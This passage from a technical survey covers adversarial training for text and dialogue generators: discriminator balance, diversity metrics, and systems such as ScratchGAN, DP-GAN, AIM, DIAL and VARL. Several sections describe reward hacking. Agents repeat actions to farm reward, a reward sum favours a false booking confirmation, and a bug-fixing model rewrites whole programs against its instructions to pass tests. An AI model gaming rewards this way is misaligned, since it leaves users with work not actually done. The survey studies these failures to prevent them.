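and the update for a reply is at most $\varepsilon$ times the gradient of its log-probability. The learning signal disappears here too, but because the scores are too close together, not because the discriminator is flat.

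Taking logarithms of the scores or normalising them within a group can make the updates larger, but neither adds information. Arjovsky and Bottou found a similar trade-off for images. When the generator maximised $\log D$, its gradient grew as the discriminator improved but also became noisier, and the updates made the images worse. If one treats the discriminator's errors as random noise, these updates have infinite variance.

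Besides measuring the discriminator's accuracy, it helps to check how it ranks the generator's own replies. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a discriminator could guide the generator well even when its scores were far from 1 for real text and 0 for generated text, as long as the two groups remained distinct. Self-adversarial learning instead compares generated texts with each other. According to *Neural Language Generation*, this provides rewards more often than comparing them only with human text.

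### Update ratios, warm-up and replay buffers

The systems below keep the two networks in balance in different ways. ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, generates single sentences without a prompt. VARL, by Damani and colleagues, combines the discriminator's reward with a check for correctness.

| System | Before adversarial training | Discriminator updates per generator update | Other measures |
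|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | Likelihood training for the generator, pretraining for the discriminator | 5 | Likelihood update on a human reply after each reward update |
| ScratchGAN | None | 1 | Large batches, regularised discriminator |
| GAD | One pass through the data for both networks, with the discriminator alone for the first 10 steps | 1 | Penalty for moving away from a reference model |
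| VARL | Likelihood training for two of the three tasks, then 20 steps for the discriminator alone | 1, skipped when the discriminator is accurate enough | Replay buffer; penalty as in GAD for stories |

GAD and VARL use a modern substitute for the updates on human replies, a penalty that lowers the generator's objective as its word probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. Damani and colleagues found that their story generators did not train stably without this penalty. The generator cannot learn anything new about human replies from the penalty, but a sudden loss of fluency becomes less likely.

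An update ratio that works in one system is at best a starting point for another, because the size of each update matters as much as the number. ScratchGAN made one discriminator update per generator update, but its discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's on news text and 18 times on Wikipedia text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also tried five discriminator updates per generator update, the ratio used in 2017, and it failed. This does not contradict the 2017 result, because pretraining and regular updates on human replies protected the generator in that system.

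A discriminator that is too weak also causes problems. When Chi and colleagues warmed up the student but not the discriminator, the student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from likelihood training alone. On three other sets of prompts, it fell from 50.0 to 47.7. They attribute the drop to the discriminator's inability to give the improved student informative feedback. ScratchGAN's developers had a similar problem when they started with a simple discriminator and later replaced it with a more complex one. They suspect that balance is hard to achieve if one network has trained without the other.

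The right length for the warm-up is unclear. GAD's took about 800 steps, while VARL trained its discriminator alone for 20. The warm-up is meant to teach the discriminator to rank the generator's replies meaningfully before those rankings start to change the generator, so the ranking test described earlier is a better guide to when to end it than a fixed number of steps.

A larger discriminator did not help either. When Chi and colleagues paired their 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. For the 7-billion-parameter student, a discriminator twice its size lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5, a difference too small to be meaningful. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two networks should be similar in size. But UserLM-2.0's discriminator was about a twentieth of the size of its generator and still worked better than the alternatives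 tested, so the two networks do not always need to be similar in size.

During training, VARL measures the discriminator's accuracy on the generator's latest batch and updates the discriminator only if that accuracy is below 80%. Otherwise the discriminator stays fixed while the generator catches up. If the generator's answers begin to fool the paused discriminator, its accuracy falls and the updates resume. Damani and colleagues also train the discriminator only on generated answers that pass the correctness check, so it cannot raise its accuracy by rejecting answers that are obviously wrong.

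If the discriminator trains on only the generator's latest replies, it may lose the ability to detect an earlier exploit, which the generator can then use again. VARL addresses this with two replay buffers, one holding recent replies and the other a roughly uniform random sample of all earlier replies. Each discriminator batch draws half of its machine-generated examples from each buffer.

The older examples also shift the score. Suppose people use a reply 30% of the time, and the generator's rate has fallen from 90% to 30%. The reply makes up 60% of the machine examples in the mixed batch, so its ideal score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 0.33. With only current examples it would be 0.5. The buffer therefore keeps discouraging a reply for a while after the generator has stopped overusing it. This makes the generator slower to overuse the reply again, but it can also push the generator's rate below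 the human one.

There is little direct evidence on how much a replay buffer helps. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried training against earlier versions of the generator and discriminator, but the results were no better than with a single up-to-date pair. VARL's main experiments use its stabilising measures together, so they do not isolate the buffer's effect.

### ScratchGAN: training without likelihood pretraining

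ScratchGAN shows that the breakdown of 2017 is avoidable even without likelihood training. Its generator starts with random parameters and produces strings of unrelated words. A discriminator that judged only whole sentences would reject all of them, so ScratchGAN's discriminator scores the sentence after every word. The reward at word $t$ is

$$r_t = 2D_t - 1,$$

where $D_t$ is the estimated probability that the sentence so far comes from real text. The reward runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the discriminator is undecided. A sentence that starts well and then falls apart can thus earn something for its opening.

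Each word also gets credit for later rewards, but more distant rewards count for less. A reward two words later counted for about 5% of its value in the best model for news text, and about 62% in the best model for Wikipedia text. In the news model, a word's credit therefore depended almost entirely on the rewards closest to it.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained their generator on batches of 512 or 768 sentences. Averaging over 512 independent samples makes the gradient estimate about 23 times less noisy than using one sample. When they added the components of their system one at a time, the larger batches helped most. Regularising the discriminator also helped considerably, by keeping it from memorising the training sentences. Their methods included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network's input during training, and weight decay, which discourages large parameter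 values.

ScratchGAN was evaluated by converting real and generated sentences into vectors and measuring the distance between the two sets. On news text, the distance was 0.015 for ScratchGAN and 0.084 for a system similar to SeqGAN without pretraining. Across 50 training runs with different random starting points, the average distance was 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or suffered mode collapse. This stability is striking for a kind of training that *Neural Language Generation* describes as frequently unstable and extremely sensitive to its starting point and settings.

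The comparison with likelihood training is less clear. ScratchGAN did slightly better on the distance between sentence vectors, but its perplexity on news text was 154, against 42 for the likelihood-trained model. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had chosen the best version of ScratchGAN by vector distance and the best likelihood-trained model by perplexity, so each model did better on the measure used to select it. ScratchGAN's sentences also had obvious flaws, such as one that ended with "our families are coming from a friend of a family".

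Both of ScratchGAN's networks used word vectors pretrained on other text, so training wasn't entirely from scratch. The generator also produced text without a preceding message to respond to, and its training sentences had at most 100 words. The experiment shows that policy gradient can train a text generator stably without updates on human replies, but it gives no reason to abandon likelihood pretraining for dialogue, where a pretrained model is readily available.

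### Warning signs during training

No single number shows whether the generator and discriminator are in balance, so the following signs are more informative together. Some of the suggested responses to them come from the experiments above, and others follow from how adversarial training works.

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out human replies keeps rising | The generator is losing its fluency | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add likelihood updates or a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model |
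| Nearly all sampled replies score close to zero, with little difference between them | The discriminator is too far ahead | Pause its updates, lower its learning rate or reward each word |
| The discriminator performs near chance on replies that are clearly machine-made | The discriminator is too weak | Train it alone before updating the generator again |
| The discriminator is much more accurate on its training data than on new conversations | It is memorising examples | Add data, dropout or weight decay |
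| Reply length or style swings back and forth | The networks are chasing each other | Make smaller generator updates, add a replay buffer or hide the feature from the discriminator |
| Runs with different random starting points give very different results | The gradient estimates are too noisy | Use larger batches or more samples per history |

When several warning signs appear together, the order of the fixes matters. If perplexity is rising and all the scores are near zero, it makes sense to go back to an earlier checkpoint before pausing the discriminator, because pausing it will not restore the generator's lost fluency. Damani and colleagues report that warm-up, a replay buffer and an accuracy threshold reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

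## Detecting and countering loss of variety

A generator can train stably and produce fluent text yet still show mode collapse, which takes two forms in dialogue. It may give one safe reply, such as "I'm not sure what you mean", to many different histories, or it may keep repeating the same phrase within one conversation. A user would notice the repeated phrase in a single chat, but detecting the overused reply requires comparing many conversations.

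### What a discriminator misses when it sees one reply at a time

A discriminator that scores single replies can penalise "I don't know" only for being too common, and the penalty is fairly mild. An ideal discriminator would still give a score of 0.33 to a reply that the generator uses twice as often as people do, but would score a garbled reply that people never write close to zero. The penalty also takes effect only after the discriminator has retrained.

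The generator can also produce uninformative replies in several different wordings. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* gives the examples "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". Each wording appears less often than a single stock reply would, so its overuse is harder to detect.

A discriminator can detect repetition only within the part of the conversation it receives. The 2017 discriminator of Li and colleagues received two utterances and the reply, so it could not detect a phrase repeated from six turns earlier. In image generation, one remedy for collapse is to have the discriminator compare all the samples in a batch, which exposes near-duplicates. Scoring whole conversations similarly exposes repeated phrases.

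Even when the discriminator detects an overused reply, the generator may just start overusing a different one, as happened with large steps in the three-reply example. Replies pooled from the whole training run would then look varied even though each version of the generator gave nearly the same reply every time, so it is important to measure variety separately at each checkpoint.

### Distinct-n, word entropy and MAUVE

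The most common measure of variety is distinct-n, the number of different sequences of $n$ consecutive words divided by the total number of such sequences. Take four replies:

- "I don't know"
- "I don't know"
- "I don't know what you mean"
- "My name is John"

They contain 2, 2, 5 and 3 word pairs, 12 in total. Eight are different, because "I don't" and "don't know" each occur three times. Distinct-2 is therefore 8/12, or 0.67. Some of the results quoted earlier use the number of words as the denominator instead, which here would give 8/16, or 0.50.

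Distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, because common word pairs keep recurring. Writing out the four replies twice would halve the score to 0.33. Comparisons are fair only between samples of similar size. Random strings of words would score close to 1, so the target is the score of human text rather than the highest possible score.

Distinct-n ignores how evenly a generator uses its words. Suppose a text of 100 words contains only two different words. Distinct-1 is 0.02 whether each word occurs 50 times or one occurs 99 times and the other once. Word entropy separates the two cases:

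$$H = -\sum_w p(w) \log p(w),$$

where $p(w)$ is the share of the text that consists of word $w$. With logarithms to base 2, the even text has an entropy of 1 and the uneven one an entropy of 0.08. The same formula works for longer sequences. Unlike distinct-n, entropy tends to rise with the amount of text, so a wordy generator can look more varied on one measure and less varied on the other.

MAUVE compares generated text with human text. A language model converts each message into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into groups of similar messages. Let $P$ be the distribution of generated messages over these groups and $Q$ the distribution of human messages. MAUVE forms mixtures $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$ for many values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergences of $P$ and of $Q$ from each mixture. The divergence of $P$ is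 large if the generator writes things that people rarely write, and that of $Q$ is large if the generator misses things that people write, as it does after mode collapse. Plotting the two divergences against each other on rescaled axes gives a curve, and the area under it is the MAUVE score. A score of 1 means that the two distributions over groups are identical.

None of these measures depends on whether a reply fits the conversation before it. Shuffling the replies among the conversations would leave the pooled distinct-n, entropy and MAUVE unchanged.

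### DP-GAN: rewarding text that the discriminator finds surprising

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, traced the lack of variety to saturated classifier scores. After ten passes of training, their classifier identified generated text with 98.35% accuracy for Yelp reviews and 99.63% for Amazon food reviews. Most generated text then scored close to zero, so "Love it!" received almost the same reward as a sentence praising the brisket. Scores also bunch together at the top, where a mildly novel sentence might get 0.997 and a very novel one 0.998.

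Their system, DP-GAN, uses a language model as its discriminator. The reward for the word at position $k$ is

$$R_k = -\log D(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

where $D$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to this word after the preceding ones. If it gives "know" a probability of 0.9 after "I don't", the word earns 0.11. A word with a probability of 0.001 earns 6.9. The reward has no upper limit, so it does not saturate the way a probability does.

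Xu and colleagues trained the discriminator to maximise the average reward on human text and minimise it on generated text. Unlike an ordinary language model, the discriminator learns to predict human text badly and generated text well, so the generator's stock phrases lose their reward.

High rewards for human text are meant to keep nonsense from scoring above fluent writing, but they only partly prevent it. If neither people nor the generator would write a word at some point in a sentence, the word appears there in neither set of training examples. The discriminator may therefore give it a low probability, and so a high reward, until the generator starts using it and the discriminator retrains. The discriminator's objective also has no maximum, because it can always give human words lower probabilities. DP-GAN's updates on human text, like those in the 2017 system, probably helped keep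 its output fluent.

The generator's reward for a word combines $R_k$ with the average for the whole sentence. The discriminator computes all of these values in one pass, without rollouts. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained on 1.8 million examples from OpenSubtitles and tested on 12,000. The table shows their counts, with the fourth column calculated from the second and third.

| Training | Words generated | Distinct word pairs | Distinct pairs per word | Distinct replies |
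|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 81,100 | 4,400 | 0.054 | 4,100 |
| SeqGAN, adapted to dialogue | 83,400 | 4,500 | 0.054 | 4,500 |
| DP-GAN, sentence reward only | 112,200 | 5,200 | 0.046 | 5,600 |
| DP-GAN, word reward only | 79,400 | 7,700 | 0.097 | 6,000 |
| DP-GAN, both | 97,300 | 10,800 | 0.111 | 8,000 |

The last column measures collapse across conversations. The likelihood-trained model gave only about 4,100 different replies to 12,000 histories, and DP-GAN nearly doubled that number.

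The results also qualify the explanation. Replacing the classifier's score with an unsaturated score for the whole sentence raised the number of distinct replies, but not the number of distinct word pairs per word. Most of the gain in distinct pairs came from rewarding single words. The combined reward also made replies about 20% longer in dialogue and lengthened the Yelp reviews far more, raising their total word count from 151,200 to 406,800.

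Three annotators ranked the systems' output for 200 examples, with lower ranks being better. For variety in dialogue, DP-GAN's average rank was 1.50, against 1.71 for SeqGAN and 1.84 for likelihood training. It ranked slightly behind SeqGAN on fluency, at 1.30 against 1.20. The two tied on relevance at 1.13, though the annotators agreed poorly on this measure. The tie is unsurprising, since DP-GAN's reward formula does not include the dialogue history.

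### AIM: rewarding replies that identify their prompt

Adversarial information maximization (AIM), also from 2018, links each reply to its prompt with a third network, a backward model that estimates from a reply which prompt led to it. "I don't know" could follow almost any prompt, so the true one gets a low probability. AIM answered a question about missing socks with "I have one left handed", which could follow far fewer prompts.

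The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing the reply reduces uncertainty about the prompt. Its exact value is too hard to compute, but the backward model provides a lower bound:

$$I(x;y) \;\ge\; H(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log b(x \mid y)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply drawn from the generator, and $b(x \mid y)$ is the probability the backward model assigns to the prompt given the reply. Training can't change $H(x)$, the entropy of the prompts, so AIM rewards the generator with $\log b(x \mid y)$, by policy gradient, and adds this term to the adversarial objective with a weight of 0.1. The mutual-information system of 2015 used a similar score only to choose among finished replies, whereas AIM uses it to train the generator.

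With four equally common prompts, if the generator gives them all the same reply, the best backward model can only give each prompt a probability of one quarter, and the reward is $\log 0.25$, or −1.39. If each prompt has its own reply, the reward can rise to zero. The term therefore penalises giving many prompts the same reply, without relying on a discriminator to detect how common that reply is.

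However, it does not require variety among the replies to a single prompt. A generator that always gave the same specific reply to a given prompt would reach the maximum, and so would one that repeated the prompt. AIM relies on the discriminator to prevent both. Like GAN-AEL, it feeds the discriminator blended words, but it gives the most probable word more weight in the blend. It also adds random noise to the generator's summary of the prompt.

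The backward model can also become bland and predict the same few prompts for every reply. A second version, DAIM, trains the backward model adversarially as well, with a discriminator that both directions share.

The experiments used 2 million message–reply pairs from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter. Entropy in this table is for sequences of four words.

| Training | Reddit: distinct-2 | Reddit: entropy | Twitter: distinct-2 | Twitter: entropy |
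|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.153 | 6.81 | 0.084 | 6.43 |
| Likelihood, replies chosen by mutual information | 0.127 | 7.14 | 0.105 | 7.16 |
| Adversarial only | 0.199 | 7.86 | 0.102 | 6.63 |
| AIM | 0.205 | 8.01 | 0.092 | 7.25 |
| DAIM | 0.220 | 8.13 | 0.137 | 7.91 |
| Human replies | 0.616 | 9.57 | – | – |

On Reddit, the discriminator accounted for most of the gain in variety, and the new term added little. On Twitter, AIM scored below plain adversarial training on distinct-2 but well above it on entropy, so which system looks more varied depends on the measure. The new term had a clearer effect on relevance. AIM beat plain adversarial training on every automatic measure of relevance in both datasets.

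Human judges found DAIM's replies only slightly more informative than those of two other systems. Seven judges compared each pair of replies to 600 Reddit messages, and they favoured DAIM over the likelihood-trained model in 53.2% of judgements and over the mutual-information system in 51.6%. They judged human replies more informative than DAIM's in 61.5%. DAIM took about 3.5 times as much computation as likelihood training, while adversarial training alone took 1.7 times as much.

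### DIAL: preference pairs from whole conversations

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) used a discriminator that reads entire conversations. They simulated users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, to find its faults before real users encountered them. The work first appeared in December 2025 as *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, and the team revised it in 2026.

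The generator is a language model with 70 billion parameters, first trained by maximum likelihood on up to 160,000 real sessions. It writes the user's next message based on a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions and of the session it is to simulate, and the conversation so far. After every user message, a discriminator with 8 billion parameters estimates whether the session is real.

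If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the session is real after message $t$, the reward for that message is the change in log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

A message that lowers the discriminator's estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 receives a reward of −1.39. One that raises it from 0.997 to 0.998 still receives 0.41, so saturation is much less of a problem than with raw probabilities. If a user message unnaturally repeats a phrase from ten turns earlier, the discriminator can detect the repetition and assign the penalty to that message.

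If the discriminator is ideal and the chatbot behaves the same way in real and simulated sessions, the reward reduces to $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the probability that a real user would write this message at this point and $q$ is the probability that the simulator would. The reward is negative for messages the simulator overuses and positive for those it underuses.

Each round of training has five steps:

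1. Simulate sessions with the current generator.
2. Train a new discriminator on real sessions and these simulated ones.
3. Select messages in the simulated sessions by their reward, including the worst ones, and sample eight alternatives for each.
4. Pair a high-scoring alternative with a low-scoring one, and keep the pair only if the first has a positive reward and the second a negative one.
5. Train the generator to prefer the better message in each pair, then return to step 1.

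The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no sampling during the update. For a preferred message $u^+$ and a rejected one $u^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q_\theta(u^+)}{q_{\text{old}}(u^+)} - \log\frac{q_\theta(u^-)}{q_{\text{old}}(u^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the probability under the generator being trained, $q_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under the generator from the previous round, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred message more probable relative to the rejected one, but each pair has less influence as the gap widens. The constant $\beta$, set to 1, controls how quickly that influence falls. A round took about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 55 for the initial likelihood training.

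The last column of the results table gives the percentage of trials in which human annotators identified the real session when shown it side by side with a simulated one.

| Simulator | Distinct-2 | Word entropy | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.728 | 6.18 | 67% |
| DIAL, round 1 | 0.839 | 6.38 | 64% |
| DIAL, round 2 | 0.821 | 6.52 | 56% |
| DIAL, round 3 | 0.841 | 6.51 | 55% |
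| Real users | 0.872 | 6.60 | – |

The entropy figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which reported a distinct-2 of 0.861 for real users. On MultiWOZ, a public collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, DIAL raised distinct-2 from 0.106 to 0.211, so the gain extends beyond mental health.

Nearly all the gain in distinct-2 came in the first round, and the score dropped in the second before recovering in the third. The annotators' accuracy, by contrast, fell most in the second round. Zhu and colleagues describe the changes in variety as oscillation and say that the method needs careful tuning. They trained each configuration only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

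The human test is small, with four annotators from the team each judging 25 pairs per simulator. They learned the right answer after every trial. If the judgements were independent, a fall from 67% to 55%, with 100 judgements behind each figure, would have a p-value of about 0.08. One annotator was fooled in 36%, 24%, 52% and 52% of trials across the four simulators, and another in 24%, 56%, 40% and 44%. When the team resampled the judgements, the two later rounds usually ranked as the most realistic, but the full ranking of the four simulators recurred in only 19.5% of samples.

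The paper describes the accuracy of fresh discriminators as falling from near-perfect to near-random. In an earlier version's turn-by-turn results, the accuracy of two of the discriminators rose from about 53% after the first turn to 87% and 90% after the 25th. Each message adds evidence, so a simulator that is hard to recognise after a few messages can still be easy to recognise over a long session.

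The simulator is also meant to predict how often a chatbot will make mistakes with real users. A language model searched real and simulated sessions with 14 chatbots for faults such as dismissive replies or repeated questions. In the earlier version's results, the correlation between simulated and real fault rates rose from 0.53 after likelihood training to 0.82 after round two, then fell to 0.78. The simulated mix of faults was closest to the real mix in round three. The fault detector is unreliable, since a human reviewer agreed with only 45.2% of the faults it flagged.

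A second test checked whether simulation could predict the result of a change to three chatbots. The paper reports consistent trends, but for one chatbot the simulated fault rate rose from 1.78% to 2.13% while the real rate fell from 1.54% to 1.42%. The simulations in this test also came from the likelihood-trained simulator, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of adversarial training.

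Zhu and colleagues claim that training in separate rounds naturally prevents reward hacking. They argue that policy gradient would keep optimising against a fixed discriminator until it found a flaw, and that retraining the discriminator throughout would take a lot of compute. They did not train a comparison system by policy gradient, so the claim is untested. DIAL's discriminator is also fixed within a round. If it scores long messages higher, the preferred message in most pairs will be the longer one, and training will make messages longer. Small rounds limit how much longer messages can get before a new discriminator corrects the problem, but frequent retraining and a penalty for moving away from a reference model can also limit reward hacking under policy gradient.

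### Why adversarial training can reduce variety or restore it

DIAL used adversarial training to recover variety that likelihood training had lost, even though adversarial training has a reputation for causing mode collapse. Both outcomes occur because the reward depends on what the generator currently tends to produce.

As in the three-reply example, an up-to-date discriminator gives higher rewards to replies that the generator uses less often than people do. If the generator's replies are less varied than people's, small training steps on these rewards make them more varied. If the discriminator is out of date or the steps are too large, the generator overshoots the human mix of replies and can collapse.

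DIAL trains a new discriminator in every round to keep it current, and it limits each update by using only filtered pairs. Its simulator is pretrained and starts with a much wider range of language than the generators of 2017 had, so its eight samples often include a more natural alternative to an overused phrase. VARL, which also starts from a pretrained model and keeps its discriminator up to date, made generated stories more varied as well.

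DIAL restored variety that had been lost in the later part of likelihood training. Before any training on Ash sessions, the underlying language model scored only 0.651 on distinct-2, perhaps partly because it wrote more. Likelihood training on 40,000 sessions raised the score to 0.782, and further training, on up to 160,000 sessions, lowered it to 0.728. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to the model learning common patterns at the expense of rare ones. In theory, likelihood training should not cause this, because it heavily penalises a model for giving human text a very low probability. The way a model chooses its words can also reduce variety. A low sampling temperature, for instance, favours the most probable words.

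Zhu and colleagues calculated distinct-2 separately for each session and then averaged the results, so the rise to 0.841 mainly reflects less repetition within conversations. It does not rule out collapse across conversations, because a simulator that used the same varied script for every user would score just as well.

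## Adding a reward for doing the task

A varied, natural reply can still be useless. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four at seven, and the assistant answers "You're all set for seven!" without making a booking. People who take bookings often write sentences like this, so a discriminator given only the text will probably score it highly.

The remedy is to also reward the system for completing the task. This is easiest in task-oriented dialogue, where a system uses a database to handle requests for restaurants, hotels or tickets. The system usually receives a bonus at the end of the conversation if it did what the user wanted and a penalty if it did not. Real users seldom report whether they got what they wanted, so researchers mostly train with simulated users, whose goals are known. The dialogue systems below choose actions, such as "confirm the type of food", rather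 than words, so their discriminators evaluate those choices.

### Learning from successful conversations

*Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (Liu and Lane, 2018) uses a discriminator's score in place of user feedback. The agent helps users find a restaurant by area, food and price. Liu and Lane first trained it with maximum likelihood on 1,612 recorded conversations. The discriminator takes a whole conversation as input, including a summary of the database results at each turn. During adversarial training, it learns from successful conversations as positive examples and the agent's latest conversations, successful or not, as negative examples.

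The choice of positive examples links the score to the task. If they were ordinary human conversations, an ideal discriminator would reward the agent for failing as often as people do. Because they are all successful conversations, any failure the discriminator can detect should score close to zero.

The agent's only reward is the score it receives at the end of the conversation. Each earlier turn is credited with 5% less than the turn after it. After 6,000 simulated conversations, the agent's success rate was 7.4% higher than after likelihood training. A hand-designed reward, which gave points for each requirement understood and each question answered, raised it by 4.2%. Liu and Lane rewarded a third agent for actual success and treated its performance as the upper limit. Training was less stable with the discriminator than with the fixed rewards, because the discriminator kept changing.

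The method still needs success labels to get started. A discriminator trained on only 100 successful examples gave rewards too poor to learn from, and 250 examples brought no clear improvement. Results improved as the number approached 1,000. The best discriminator design classified only 70.6% of test conversations correctly, so a fairly crude score was enough to improve the agent on this simple task.

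Training can also discourage strategies that work. Many of the positive examples come from recorded conversations or from the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. If the agent then finds a different way to succeed, the discriminator gives its new conversations low scores because they don't resemble any positive example. Liu and Lane addressed this mismatch by giving the agent positive user feedback in 10% or 20% of conversations and adding those conversations to the positive examples. This raised the success rate, but it again required some of the feedback that the discriminator was supposed to replace.

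### Harder tasks and a simpler explanation

The advantage over a hand-written reward shrank on a harder task. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) retested the method on MultiWOZ, where one conversation may involve a hotel, a restaurant and a train. The paper compared it with its own system, GDPL, which learns a value for each action in each situation, so the agent gets a reward at every turn. Training raises the values of actions in human conversations and lowers the values of the agent's own actions. The table gives success rates with two simulated users, one rule-based and one a neural network.

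| Reward | Rule-based user | Neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, mostly at the end | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Liu and Lane's discriminator, at the end | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| GDPL, at every turn | 86.5% | 19.7% |

GDPL's large lead with the rule-based user is only partly due to more frequent rewards. When Takanobu and colleagues held back GDPL's rewards until the end of the conversation, it still succeeded 76.4% of the time. With the neural user, which often responded unreasonably, every system did badly and the differences between them were small.

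In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) concluded that the adversarial part of GDPL mainly stops the agent from repeating itself. If training only raises the values of human actions, nearly all of them end up with high positive values. The agent can then collect reward indefinitely by repeating "Would you like to try abc restaurant?", which is the survival bonus described earlier. Adversarial training lowers the value of the repeated action because the agent uses it far more often than people do.

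A fixed rule can serve the same purpose. Shimoyama and colleagues trained a reward to separate human actions from random ones, froze it, and added a penalty of 30,000 for repeating the same action in the same situation. The agent trained this way succeeded more often than GDPL. GDPL's success rate began to fall after the tenth round of training, as it increasingly told users that nothing matched their request, which made the simulated user leave at once. Its success rate did not fall when the researchers removed conversations containing this action from the human examples.

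They describe the drift as mode collapse. The policy may also have learned to end dialogues early to escape negative rewards, a problem seen in imitation learning. Either way, the result weakens the case for adversarial training on this task, although the experiment tested only GDPL, with a single rule-based simulated user.

### Using the discriminator alongside a task reward

If a program can check success, the discriminator can supplement the task reward rather than replace it. A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation gives the agent little guidance on which of a dozen actions helped. Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) used a discriminator to judge each action in conversations about booking cinema tickets in *Adversarial Advantage Actor-Critic Model for Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning*.

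In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts future reward, which provides a baseline. Peng's system adds the discriminator as a second critic. After each simulated conversation, training proceeds as follows:

1. Update the actor using the task reward, which depends on whether it booked a ticket that met the user's requirements.
2. Update the actor again, using $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward for each action.
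3. Update the discriminator on the actor's actions and the example actions.

Here $D$ must be the probability that an action comes from the examples. The paper's equations have the labels reversed, which would reward the actor for actions the discriminator can tell apart from the examples, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

The agent succeeded in 87.5% of 5,000 simulated conversations, compared with 81.2% for the same kind of agent without the discriminator, and needed 13.5 turns on average instead of 15.4. The shorter conversations suggest that the task reward kept the agent from stalling to collect more of the discriminator reward, which is always positive.

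However, the examples were 50 successful conversations by another trained agent, so the discriminator rewarded the new agent for resembling a competent program rather than a person. Peng and colleagues also did not test whether likelihood training on those 50 conversations would have helped as much.

The two rewards can also be added together. In *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) added $\log D$ at every turn to a hand-written reward of 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. They first trained the discriminator against a separate generator of made-up situations and actions, then froze it. With one common learning method, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often with the combined reward than with the hand-written reward alone. Freezing the discriminator may be less risky here than in open conversation,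 because the agent had only 300 actions to choose from and therefore fewer ways to exploit the score.

The task reward dominates this sum. Success scores 120 points more than failure, while ten turns with $D = 0.5$ subtract only 6.9 points. With different scales, the discriminator reward could easily dominate instead.

### Adding or multiplying

For the earlier request for a table at seven, the task check gives 1 if the assistant made the booking and 0 if it did not. The scores below are invented.

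| Reply | Task check | $D$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're all set for seven!", with no booking | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Reservation status: confirmed. Party size: 4.", with a booking | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The reply with a real booking scores higher under both rewards. But if the designer doubles the weight of the discriminator's score, the sum becomes 1.8 for the false confirmation and 1.2 for the real booking, so training favours the false confirmation. Adding therefore lets a system make up for failing at the task by sounding human. When the scores are multiplied, a failed task earns zero however natural the reply is. Doubling the discriminator's score changes the products to 0 and 0.2, which leaves their order the same.

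Multiplying the rewards, however, lets a more confident discriminator nearly cancel the task reward. If it lowers the score of the stilted but correct reply to 0.001, the product is also 0.001, barely more than the false reply earns. The sum would still favour the correct reply, by 1.001 to 0.9. A product also gives the generator nothing to learn from when every sampled reply fails the task. In UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues combine the two approaches by multiplying a basic quality check by the sum of the naturalness and task rewards.

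### VARL: correct answers that look human

VARL uses the product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\; D(\phi(y), x),$$

where $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise. The function $\phi$ is a feature extractor, which decides what the discriminator sees of the answer.

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on fixing bugs, writing stories and solving arithmetic puzzles. None of these is a dialogue task, so the results don't show how well the combined reward would work in conversation. A booking system could supply a similar check on whether the task was done, but casual conversation has no obvious equivalent.

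**Fixing bugs.** The generator had to correct a faulty program, and the check was whether the result passed a set of tests. The feature extractor removed the generator's written reasoning, which the human fixes did not have. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the sizes of its edits closely matched those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the generator learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against its instructions.

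For story writing, no program can check whether a story is good, so a language model compared each generated story with a human one, and $c$ was 1 if the model chose the generated story. The discriminator took short descriptions of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality as input. When a different, stronger model compared the stories, the share of generated stories that beat the human one rose from 2% to 22%.

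Training on the judge's preference alone gave a slightly higher share but made the stories much more alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories.

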